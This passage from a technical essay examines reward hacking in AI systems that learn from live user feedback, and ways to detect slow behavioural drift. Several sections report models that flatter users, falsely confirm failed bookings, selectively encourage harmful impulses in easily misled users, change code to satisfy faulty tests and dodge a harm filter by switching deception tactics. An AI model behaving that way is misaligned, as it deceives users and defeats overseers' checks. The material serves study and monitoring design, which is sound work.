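|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.1% |

The share of broken calls grows because each update makes attempts less likely, and the probabilities must add up to 1. On an easy task, where nine attempts in ten succeed, the average reward for an attempt is 0.8, and the share of broken calls falls to 0.1% after ten updates. The same rule therefore produces a model that breaks its tool calls only on tasks where it is likely to fail.

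GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for training on coding tests, would largely avoid this effect, because the advantages of the scored attempts at a task average zero even when the task is hard. But GRPO needs several attempts at each task, and a live user normally makes a request once. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prototype that updates part of a model's weights while people use it, rules out GRPO for this reason. A live learner has to compare each attempt with a broader standard, such as the learner's average reward across all tasks, which makes attempts at hard tasks look bad.

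The same calculation applies to the clarifying questions, with a question in place of the broken call. If a good edit received a reward of 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking would have the higher expected reward whenever an edit had less than an even chance of success, even if the instructions were perfectly clear. Cursor Tab also gets zero for staying silent, but its designers chose the point at which silence becomes the better option. A remedy for Composer has to set a suitable penalty for questions, because if the penalty is too large, the model will guess when it should ask.

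### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update came from a separate round of training rather than a live loop like Cursor's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes separately, combined them in a new round of training, and evaluated the result before release.

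OpenAI's changes in April included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless separately can have this effect in combination. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery earns more reward when

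0.6w > 0.2(1 − w),

which is true for any w above 0.25. Two changes that each give a weight of 0.15 to signals like the ratings would both look safe in separate tests. Together they would give such signals a weight of 0.30, and training would favour flattery.

Results from OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions and later called that decision wrong.

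The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which was possible because it had kept a frozen copy. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so a model that earned reward by flattering users was failing the intended objective. The contribution of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is less certain, because the update also changed the data and the use of memory, and OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The case is better evidence that a sycophantic model can pass tests and get good user ratings than that user ratings alone made the model sycophantic.

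In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that users enjoy at first and later regret. But Carroll and colleagues' work on changing preferences shows that a longer horizon can also reward a system for making users more dependent or easier to please.

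### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's work on "love" reactions, or hearts, provides clearer evidence of cause and effect because the company compared three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to the reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. Meta chose hearts partly because new users with a higher proportion of them on their first day were more likely to return the following week.

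Meta trained all three versions with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 for the first, 0.1 for the second and 0.3 for the third. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.72% | none |
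| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when the user had shown no wish to leave, in one conversation after every message. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta's assistant was rewarded for asking too few questions, whereas Composer was rewarded for asking too many.

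Hearts rose 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, while replies with "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800. Nearly all the extra goodbyes therefore received no heart, and most of the increase in hearts may have come from the models' more cheerful tone. Meta found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so the average is weak evidence of whether the assistant became better at answering factual questions.

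Before the trial, Meta had checked its predictor of hearts against ten models that it had not trained on the predictor. The models' average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of hearts in live use. The predictor was therefore good at forecasting hearts, but this doesn't show that hearts measured helpfulness well. Helpfulness later dropped even though the forecast was right about whether hearts would rise or fall.

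### Training on users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned of these problems before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on the reactions of simulated users. In each round, the current model talked with the users, other language models gave the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the model on these ratings. They then used the new version to collect data for the next round, as in a product that is retrained on data from its own use.

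| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | a user feels tempted by drugs, theft or violence | encourage the user |
| Booking | the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | a user wonders whether to try something harmful | leave out the risks |
| Politics | a user's question reveals an opinion | agree, even with extreme views |

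In these first experiments, every user gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour, which became more extreme as training continued. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users gameable. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful impulses, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, it gave opposite responses to two users who differed only in their described character. This happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

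Targeting gameable users can raise approval even when there are very few of them. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of good advice 70% of the time. Encouraging everyone gets approval in 11.6% of conversations, and giving everyone good advice gets it in 69.2%. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else good advice raises this to 70.4%. That gain of 1.2 percentage points could be mistaken for an ordinary improvement, and someone who read 100 random conversations would find only about two with gameable users.

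Williams and colleagues made conventional safety examples up to 75% of the training data, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The added examples improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so they could make a harmful model look safer. Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original model, and they showed no difference when only 2% of therapy users were gameable.

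The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking environment it led to a different form of deception. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, the model tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often missed these replies. In the therapy and politics environments, it caught most of the harmful replies, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

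The study does not show how often real users reward such behaviour. The researchers designed the feedback themselves, and they describe their advice environment as unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes this less of a weakness, because the behaviour requires only a small group of users with poor judgement. That argument is reasonable for a product with hundreds of millions of users. However, the model also has to identify those users, which may be harder when their messages do not come with a written description of their character.

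The conversations included only one or two replies from the model, so the results did not depend on planning far ahead. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

Later work has extended the study more than repeated it. Meta trained a model on real users' reactions in a trial and found a milder hack. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how users can change what a model tells everyone else by deliberately submitting misleading feedback. Williams and colleagues also cite concurrent research by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human annotators' ratings led models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. An assistant may have much more information about the user who will rate it than a model usually has about its annotators. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which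 could make the product more useful but also let it learn which mistakes a team overlooks.

### Can the person giving the reward see the hack?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes hacks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and object when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

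Training on live work removes some opportunities for reward hacking. In a simulated task, Composer could pass the tests by recovering a deleted function from a leftover cache, but that doesn't help a programmer who wants a function that nobody has written yet. However, the GPT-4o update and the simulated therapy conversations seem to contradict Cursor's argument, since users approved of the behaviour that was harming them.

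One way to reconcile them is to ask whether the person giving the reward can see the hack. The table shows the answer for each case.

| Behaviour | What the user could see | Why the reward did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's broken tool calls | probably a failed response | Cursor discarded the example |
| Composer's needless questions | each question, but not the overall decline in edits | questions avoided the penalty for bad edits |
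| GPT-4o's flattery | the flattering reply | some users liked it |
| Meta's goodbyes | the goodbye | only hearts counted, so annoyance cost nothing |
| False booking confirmation, simulated | the confirmation, but not the failed tool call | users believed it |
| Encouraging drug use, simulated | the whole reply | gameable users approved |

Visibility explains the false booking well. It partly explains the clarifying questions, because each question might be reasonable on its own and the problem appears only in the average. In the other cases, the user could see the behaviour, or at least its result, but either liked it or had no way to lower the reward. Visibility therefore protects against a hack only if the user also recognises it as a failure and their objection lowers the reward.

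Even when users can discover a hack, they have to do so before the system collects their feedback. In an invented version of the booking case, a thumbs-up earns 1, a thumbs-down −1, and admitting that the booking failed earns −0.5 on average. If users discover a fraction d of false confirmations before rating them, lying earns

(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

This is higher than −0.5 whenever d is below 75%, so users who caught 70% of lies before rating would still train the assistant to lie. A user who arrives at the airport without a ticket will notice, but that may be weeks after the rating.

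Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a programmer can discover that the code doesn't run, but perhaps not that it has a security flaw or will be hard to maintain. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user responds, and it hopes feedback on a complete result will be clearer. A complete result is closer to what the user wants, but the user will have seen less of how the agent produced it.

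Cursor's examples give its argument only limited support. Cursor says that monitoring, not users' reactions, caught the decline in edits. GPT-4o's public release, however, helped expose the problem within days, even though earlier A/B tests had looked favourable. Users' complaints can reveal a hack while their ratings continue to reward it, so a company needs to read the complaints separately from the measure it trains on.

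### Learning through context and memory

An assistant can also exploit a reward without any change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model: training its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising the text it receives, which can include instructions, examples and notes from earlier tasks. All three can make behaviour that exploits an error in the score more common.

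Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it happens as a model responds to feedback within its context. Wahi traces the idea to Pan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models could exploit a reward while refining their own outputs. *COBALT* (2026) tested a version of this in programming. Models received feedback from test cases, some of them incorrect, and had to keep a correct program even when a faulty test rejected it. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with such tests reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

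More steps give a model more opportunity to exploit the score. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between coding agents' success on the proxy task and their success on the real one, and found that it grew from 26.4% with a budget of 10 steps to 57.8% with 100. The damage is limited to that task unless the system saves the results for later, in which case they become part of what it learns.

Wahi describes a production system that automatically revised a model's instructions. After one revision adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Because the instructions also applied to later inputs, one successful trick could affect many answers. Developers can read the instructions and restore an earlier version, which is harder to do with behaviour stored across billions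 of weights. But a short instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour, and reading it may not reveal how.

Agents with long-term memory can also keep learning during everyday work. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. After an attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a short rule about what to do or avoid in similar situations. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory, and 2.6 times when it was shown the correct actions after a failure. The model's weights did not change, so a company that checked only the weights would miss the change in the agent's behavior.

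The feedback in that experiment came from an automatic check of the final bank records and was always right, but customers' ratings are less dependable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent remembers which actions pleased people before. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated an approach that had earned good ratings even though it now harmed the user or the company. Without the memories, none of the models made an unsafe choice in these cases.

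The histories were artificial, but the researchers also let a customer service agent build up its own memories over 100 simulated interactions. Its behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. At the next check, on round 60, its rate of unsafe responses had jumped. Each check used only ten test requests, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but judging from the logs, the agent plausibly turned one rewarded mistake into a general rule.

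A refund is fully visible to the customer, who has good reason to approve of it. The company pays for it but doesn't give the rating. The visibility test must therefore also account for whose interests the rating represents. Shao and colleagues told the agents to treat memories as references and judge each new case independently. This reduced the average rate of unsafe choices in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

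Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, separated the effect of biased feedback from that of the memories. They gave agents a mixture of correct and misleading notes on subjects such as health and finance, then asked three rounds of related questions and saved each answer for later use. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but inconvenient advice. Without feedback, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 84% of questions in the first round and 81% in the third. With biased feedback, the figure rose from 85% to 89%.

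The biased feedback also counteracted a safeguard. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a tool for correcting its memories, unsafe answers fell from 53% to 43% over three rounds without feedback, but rose from 52% to 61% with biased feedback. This shows that biased praise can reverse an improvement that an agent would otherwise have made. The figures do not estimate the risk in a normal product, because the researchers deliberately included misleading notes and designed the user to reward bad advice.

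Memory can make an agent behave worse even when the agent exploits no reward. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models became more likely to carry out harmful requests after saving their experience of harmless tasks. For GPT-4o on a set of web tasks, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 37% to 51%. Adding ordinary instructions of the same length instead raised it only to 38%, so the longer input does not explain the increase. The saved notes mostly described how to complete tasks and rarely when to refuse. This drift is reward hacking only if the harmful actions also raised a score the system was learning from.

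A company may eventually train the contents of a model's memory into its weights. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this with two text-based games in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. The model played, wrote down lessons from its attempts, and was then trained to respond without the notes as it would have with them. The new version repeated the process, and performance improved over successive rounds. The method uses no numerical reward, but it could still train a misleading lesson from a product's users into the weights, and deleting the note would then no longer remove the behaviour.

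### Goblins in recycled outputs

OpenAI found that a harmless verbal habit had spread through its models in a similar way. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at first, but it became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The investigators found the habit concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward signal intended to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the investigators examined, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same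 problem.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI then reused some of the models' outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

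This was a minor form of reward hacking, because naming a creature could raise an answer's score for style without improving the answer. It came from OpenAI's own reward signal, not from users' ratings. Everyone could see the goblins, but a person judging answers one at a time had little reason to object to a single goblin, which might be charming.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered mentions of them out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress them.

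## Detecting slow drift across many small updates

The goblins spread through several of OpenAI's models before anyone found the cause, partly because the early increase had not seemed alarming. Products that update several times a day are especially prone to cumulative drift, a large change in behaviour made up of steps each too small to trigger an alarm. A release test that compares each version only with the previous one can approve every step.

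### A release gate that approves every step

Suppose an assistant falsely claims to have finished its work in 5% of test conversations. This rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each checkpoint, and the company releases four checkpoints a day. Its release gate blocks a checkpoint if the rate has changed by more than 1 point since the previous one. Each change is a tenth of that limit, so the gate never blocks a checkpoint. After 30 days and 120 checkpoints, the rate has risen by 12 points, to 17%.

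Comparing each checkpoint with the average of the previous ten versions doesn't catch this drift, because the average rises along with the model. The ten versions are 5.5 checkpoints old on average, so the difference stays at 0.55 points, which is too small to trigger the gate. Averaging the previous twenty versions would give a difference of 1.05 points and catch this drift, but it would miss drift half as fast.

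Moving references like these measure how fast a behaviour is changing, so a fixed reference is needed to measure how far it has moved in total. If the company compared every checkpoint with the starting version, the same 1-point limit would block the eleventh checkpoint, on the third day.

Moving references are a natural choice for a company that wants to know whether a new version is better than the one people use now, and Meta used them in trials of its chat models. Whether Cursor's rule against significantly worse Composer checkpoints prevents cumulative drift depends on which earlier version Cursor compares them with.

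### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

Medical statisticians call a similar problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied whether this could happen to diagnostic software that keeps retraining on new patients. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, and was considering rules that would let manufacturers update their algorithms automatically.

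In one simulation, the initial model's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) were both about 0.79. An update was acceptable if it raised one figure and lowered the other by no more than 0.05. The manufacturer kept proposing updates that lowered one figure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one it lowered. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two updates lowered both figures by 0.0125.

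In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between long stretches of getting worse and getting better. The table shows the final results, with one rounded figure for both sensitivity and specificity because the two were nearly equal in every case.

| Each update had to be acceptable compared with | Updates that steadily get worse | Updates that improve, then fluctuate |
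|---|---|---|
| the last approved model | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| the initial model | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| every model approved so far | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| (no updates allowed) | 0.79 | 0.70 |

In the first simulation, comparing updates with the last approved model led to bio-creep. Comparing them only with the initial model also has a weakness, seen in the second simulation, because software that has improved a lot can lose much of its gain and still beat that model.

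Comparing each update with every previously approved model worked in both simulations, but it slowed good updates. When the manufacturer proposed large improvements, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.75 under this policy and 0.78 when updates only had to match the initial model. The policy would also require many comparisons for a product like Composer, which can release more than 1,700 checkpoints a year. Using only the original version and the best one so far as references would require fewer comparisons and address both weaknesses in the table.

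These policies assume that conditions stay fairly constant. In another simulation, updates that were worse on average looked better at certain times. Even the policy of comparing with every approved model then ended at 0.63, while leaving the initial model alone gave 0.77. Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Adding up small differences

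A fixed reference makes slow drift visible, but each measurement also contains random error. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, deals with this by combining evidence from many checkpoints. It keeps a running score S, which starts at 0 and changes with each checkpoint:

S = max(0, S + x − k).

Here x is the difference between the checkpoint and the fixed reference, and k is an allowance for small differences. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h.

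In the example above, if there is no random error, x is 0.1 at the first checkpoint, 0.2 at the second, and so on. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, S stays at 0 for the first five checkpoints, because x is no greater than the allowance k. S then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, reaching 4.5 at the fourteenth checkpoint and 5.5 at the fifteenth. That is above h, so the alarm comes in less than four days, when the behaviour is up 1.5 points.

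The test still depends on the reference that x is measured against. If x were the change since the last version, it would always be 0.1 and S would stay at 0. If x were the difference from the average of the previous ten versions, S would grow by only 0.05 per checkpoint, and the alarm would take about 27 days.

### False alarms and the cost of many measures

Without random error, the 1-point gate with a fixed reference is faster than CUSUM, since it blocks the eleventh checkpoint. But if the company tests 500 conversations per checkpoint and the behaviour occurs in 5% of them, random error has a standard deviation of about 1 point. With no drift, the gate would give a false alarm at about 16% of checkpoints, or more than once every two days. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM with the settings above gives a false alarm only about once in 930 checkpoints, or nearly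 eight months.

A company that watches 100 independent measures this way would get a false alarm about every 2.3 days, and its staff might start to ignore them. Raising h from 5 to 8 reduces this to about one every 48 days. In the noise-free example, the change delays the real alarm only from the fifteenth checkpoint to the eighteenth, because S grows faster as the drift continues. The added delay is longer for a behaviour that rises slightly and then levels off, because S then grows slowly. Without random error, a permanent rise of 0.4 points would never trigger the alarm, because it is smaller than the allowance.

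Measuring also costs money. If each measure needs its own 500 test conversations, 100 measures require 200,000 scored conversations a day, far too many for people to read.

The reference needs an especially accurate measurement. If its single reading is 1 point too low, every later x is 1 point too high, S grows by 0.5 per checkpoint, and the alarm sounds at the tenth checkpoint even though nothing has changed. Measuring the reference on 50,000 conversations instead of 500 reduces its standard error to about 0.1 points.

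### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, finds its own reference in recent data. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain how it works and analyse its errors. It keeps a window of observations, each between 0 and 1, and after every new observation it tries all the ways of splitting the window into an older part and a newer part. With n₁ observations in the older part and n₂ in the newer one, it reports a change if their averages differ by at least

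√(ln(1/δ)/(2n₁)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₂)).

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent observations and compares the average of its older part with the average of its newer part. If the two differ by more than a threshold set using a confidence parameter, δ, ADWIN discards the older part. A smaller δ reduces false alarms but slows detection. The method assumes that observations are independent and fall within a known range, but it needs no estimate of how large or sudden a change will be.

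Slow drift lets the window grow for a long time before ADWIN cuts it. Suppose the company gives ADWIN 500 scored conversations from each checkpoint and sets δ to 0.01. If we ignore random variation, the window in the running example reaches about 26,000 conversations before any split shows a large enough difference. This takes 53 checkpoints, or 13 days, and by then the behaviour is up 5.3 points. Komiyama and colleagues use a much smaller δ in their proofs, which would delay the alarm to about day 26 for a stream of 100,000 conversations. Part of the delay arises because the formula allows for more random variation than a behaviour this rare would produce.

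A bigger problem for monitoring is that ADWIN discards the older data when it reports a change. This suits a bandit, which needs today's click rate, and ADWIN's average error provably approaches zero if the drift is slow enough. But a monitor also needs a record of the original behaviour. After the first alarm, ADWIN compares new data with data from a model that has already drifted, so a company using it should save the original data and add up the changes across alarms.

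### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

Repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to fresh data at 20 checkpoints, has a 64% chance of raising at least one. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that a company can check after every observation while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

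1. Before deployment, the company measures the model's average loss on a labelled sample and calculates an upper bound on the true value. With 1,000 examples, the margin in one of their simulations was about 2.5 points.
2. After deployment, it calculates a lower bound on the average loss so far and updates this bound as labels arrive. The bound is cautious enough to hold at every moment at once with a chosen probability.
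3. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 by more than a chosen tolerance.

The loss must have known limits, the observations must be independent, and someone must provide correct labels, though they can arrive late. The data may change in any way. CUSUM gives no comparable lifetime guarantee, because with normally distributed errors it will eventually raise a false alarm.

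The original test monitors a fixed model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that keep updating, by comparing the losses of successive versions with the original model's loss.

Both tests track the average since deployment, so they respond slowly to drift that begins after a long stable period. The table compares three checks in the running example, assuming a fixed reference and no random error.

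| Check | Alarm if drift starts at once | Alarm if drift starts after 100 stable days |
|---|---|---|
| 1-point gate | 11 checkpoints, up 1.1 points | 11 checkpoints, up 1.1 points |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 15 checkpoints, up 1.5 points | 15 checkpoints, up 1.5 points |
| Average since deployment, 1-point tolerance | 20 checkpoints, up 2 points | 100 checkpoints, up 10 points |

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe getting around this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has at most a 0.001 probability of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps, but a false alarm will probably come eventually. Small changes still take longer to find. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which applies change detection to harmful shifts, the expected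 detection delay is inversely related to the rise in loss.

### Monitoring with few reliable labels

Drift detectors such as ADWIN usually track error rates, so they need true labels, which are expensive to collect (*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, 2023). For reward hacking, a label has to show whether a reply served the intended objective. Clicks and thumbs-up cannot serve as these labels if they are the proxy reward.

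Schirmer and colleagues monitor a model after deployment without labels, using its uncertainty as a sign of likely errors. They tested this on image classifiers that adapted to new pictures without feedback. When they deliberately set one model's learning rate too high, it began putting every picture in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. The method assumes that any increase in false warnings is no larger than the number of errors the uncertainty score misses, and checking this requires labels. It may also work poorly for assistants, because training on approval could make a model more certain of its flattering answers, and its uncertainty would then not reveal them.

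A compromise is to combine a few human labels with many from an automatic judge. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, do this within the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's rate on unaudited cases + (human rate − judge's rate) on audited cases.

Suppose the judge flags 4% of unaudited conversations as having a problem. In a random sample that people also read, the judge flags 5% and the people flag 7%. The estimated problem rate is then 4 + (7 − 5) = 6%. If the human labels are correct and the audited sample is random, this estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the judge is. This helps detect reward hacking, because when a learner exploits a judge's blind spot, the judge's rate stays low while the human rate rises.

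The combined method detected the drift only modestly sooner than human labels alone. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, with one human-labelled and 15 machine-labelled answers per step. Its average error crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. A stronger judge brought the alarm forward to about step 450, still about 170 steps after the error crossed the limit.

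Testers can also compare a language model with a saved earlier version. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give both models the same prompts and score the answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. Their test works like a series of bets that starts with a stake of 1. Before each batch of prompts, a small neural network trained on the earlier batches is used to place a bet on how the two sets of scores will differ. If the models differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

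Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to remove its safety training, then tested for a change in toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time even for the versions closest to the original. In another experiment, they set the tolerance to the difference caused by changing only the original model's sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. This gives companies a practical way to decide how much change to accept. But a company that started a new test for every checkpoint could get a false alarm as often as once in 20 checkpoints, or every five days in the running example.

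### Unmeasured behaviour and outdated tests

All these methods need a metric to track. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so better statistics would not have revealed it. Richter and colleagues note that measuring deception, or a model's deliberate underperformance, is still an open problem. Their test is also not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that affects behaviour only after a particular trigger.

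Broad comparisons can reveal some changes that nobody anticipated. Counting every word in the outputs of two versions would have revealed the goblins without anyone looking for them. But a monitor that tracks tens of thousands of words will also flag many changes that are due to chance or don't matter.

Fixed test sets become less useful as people's requests change. For example, coding tasks written for old software libraries may be a poor test of how an assistant handles new ones. A company can instead save one version of the model as a fixed reference and compare it with the current version on a fresh random sample of recent requests. This works best for opening messages, because users write later messages in reply to the current model. The company should also keep the old prompts, since the system may have changed what its users ask for.

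The judge can also drift. If a company updates its automatic judge, or its reviewers gradually become more lenient, scores from different months are no longer comparable. Mixing old answers into each new batch shows how much of a change in scores comes from the judging.

### Harm confined to a few users

Suppose an assistant fails in half of its conversations with 2% of its users and in none of its others. If everyone uses it equally often, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point, which the release gate in the example allows. The simulated therapy model that targeted 2% of its users shows how training could produce this pattern.

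Reading random conversations can uncover it. If a problem occurs in 1% of conversations, a random audit of 300 has a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of containing at least one case. But the auditor also has to recognise it. If auditors recognise only a third of cases, the chance of finding one falls to 63%, and they need to read about 900 conversations to get back to 95%. Flattery can look like kindness, and a false booking confirmation looks normal on the page, so auditors need the records of what the system did as well as the text.

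An audit of this size is better at finding a problem than at showing that it has grown. If the rate stays at 1%, the audit will contain three cases on average, but about 8% of the time it will contain six or more by chance, so six cases would be weak evidence that the rate had doubled.

If the company knows which users are at risk, it can audit them separately. In the example, five conversations with the affected group have a 97% chance of including a failure. Feng and colleagues note that regulators can evaluate medical software within subgroups to guarantee a minimum accuracy for each. Choosing the groups is difficult. Age and language are easy to record, but a model may respond to something less obvious, such as how readily a person accepts praise. Checking hundreds of possible groups also increases the number of false alarms. Reading several conversations from each sampled user can help,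 because repeated failures with the same person are easier to notice.

### Measures outside the reward

Training puts no direct pressure on a measure that does not affect the reward. Simple counts of activity are the easiest such measures to collect. A coding company can track edits per request, clarifying questions, failed tool calls and reply length without human labels. Composer's falling edit rate exposed its habit of asking needless questions. These counts show that behaviour has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is bad.

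Delayed outcomes can be closer to the intended objective than immediate rewards. A company could check whether code is still in use after a month, or whether a customer returned a product. A learner rewarded within hours gets no credit for these outcomes, so it has little incentive to manipulate them. But they arrive too late to stop a bad release. With four releases a day, a 30-day outcome arrives 120 checkpoints later, and the user may have used dozens of versions by then.

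The system can also influence a delayed outcome. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test that predicts cancer. Its developer checks the predictions against doctors' diagnoses over the next 30 months. The results will probably affect what patients and doctors do, which could make it impossible to observe what would otherwise have happened.

Independent reviewers can judge work that users are unable or unwilling to criticise. Their ratings should stay out of the training data, and the reviewers should not know which version produced an answer. Even then, a company can weaken the review by using it too often to select models. Suppose reviewers catch a harmful version 90% of the time, and the company responds to each rejection by training another version with the same fault. Within ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that a harmful version passes. The review then becomes part of an outer loop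 that selects for faults the reviewers miss. Investigating each rejection before trying again and keeping some measures out of release decisions both reduce this risk.

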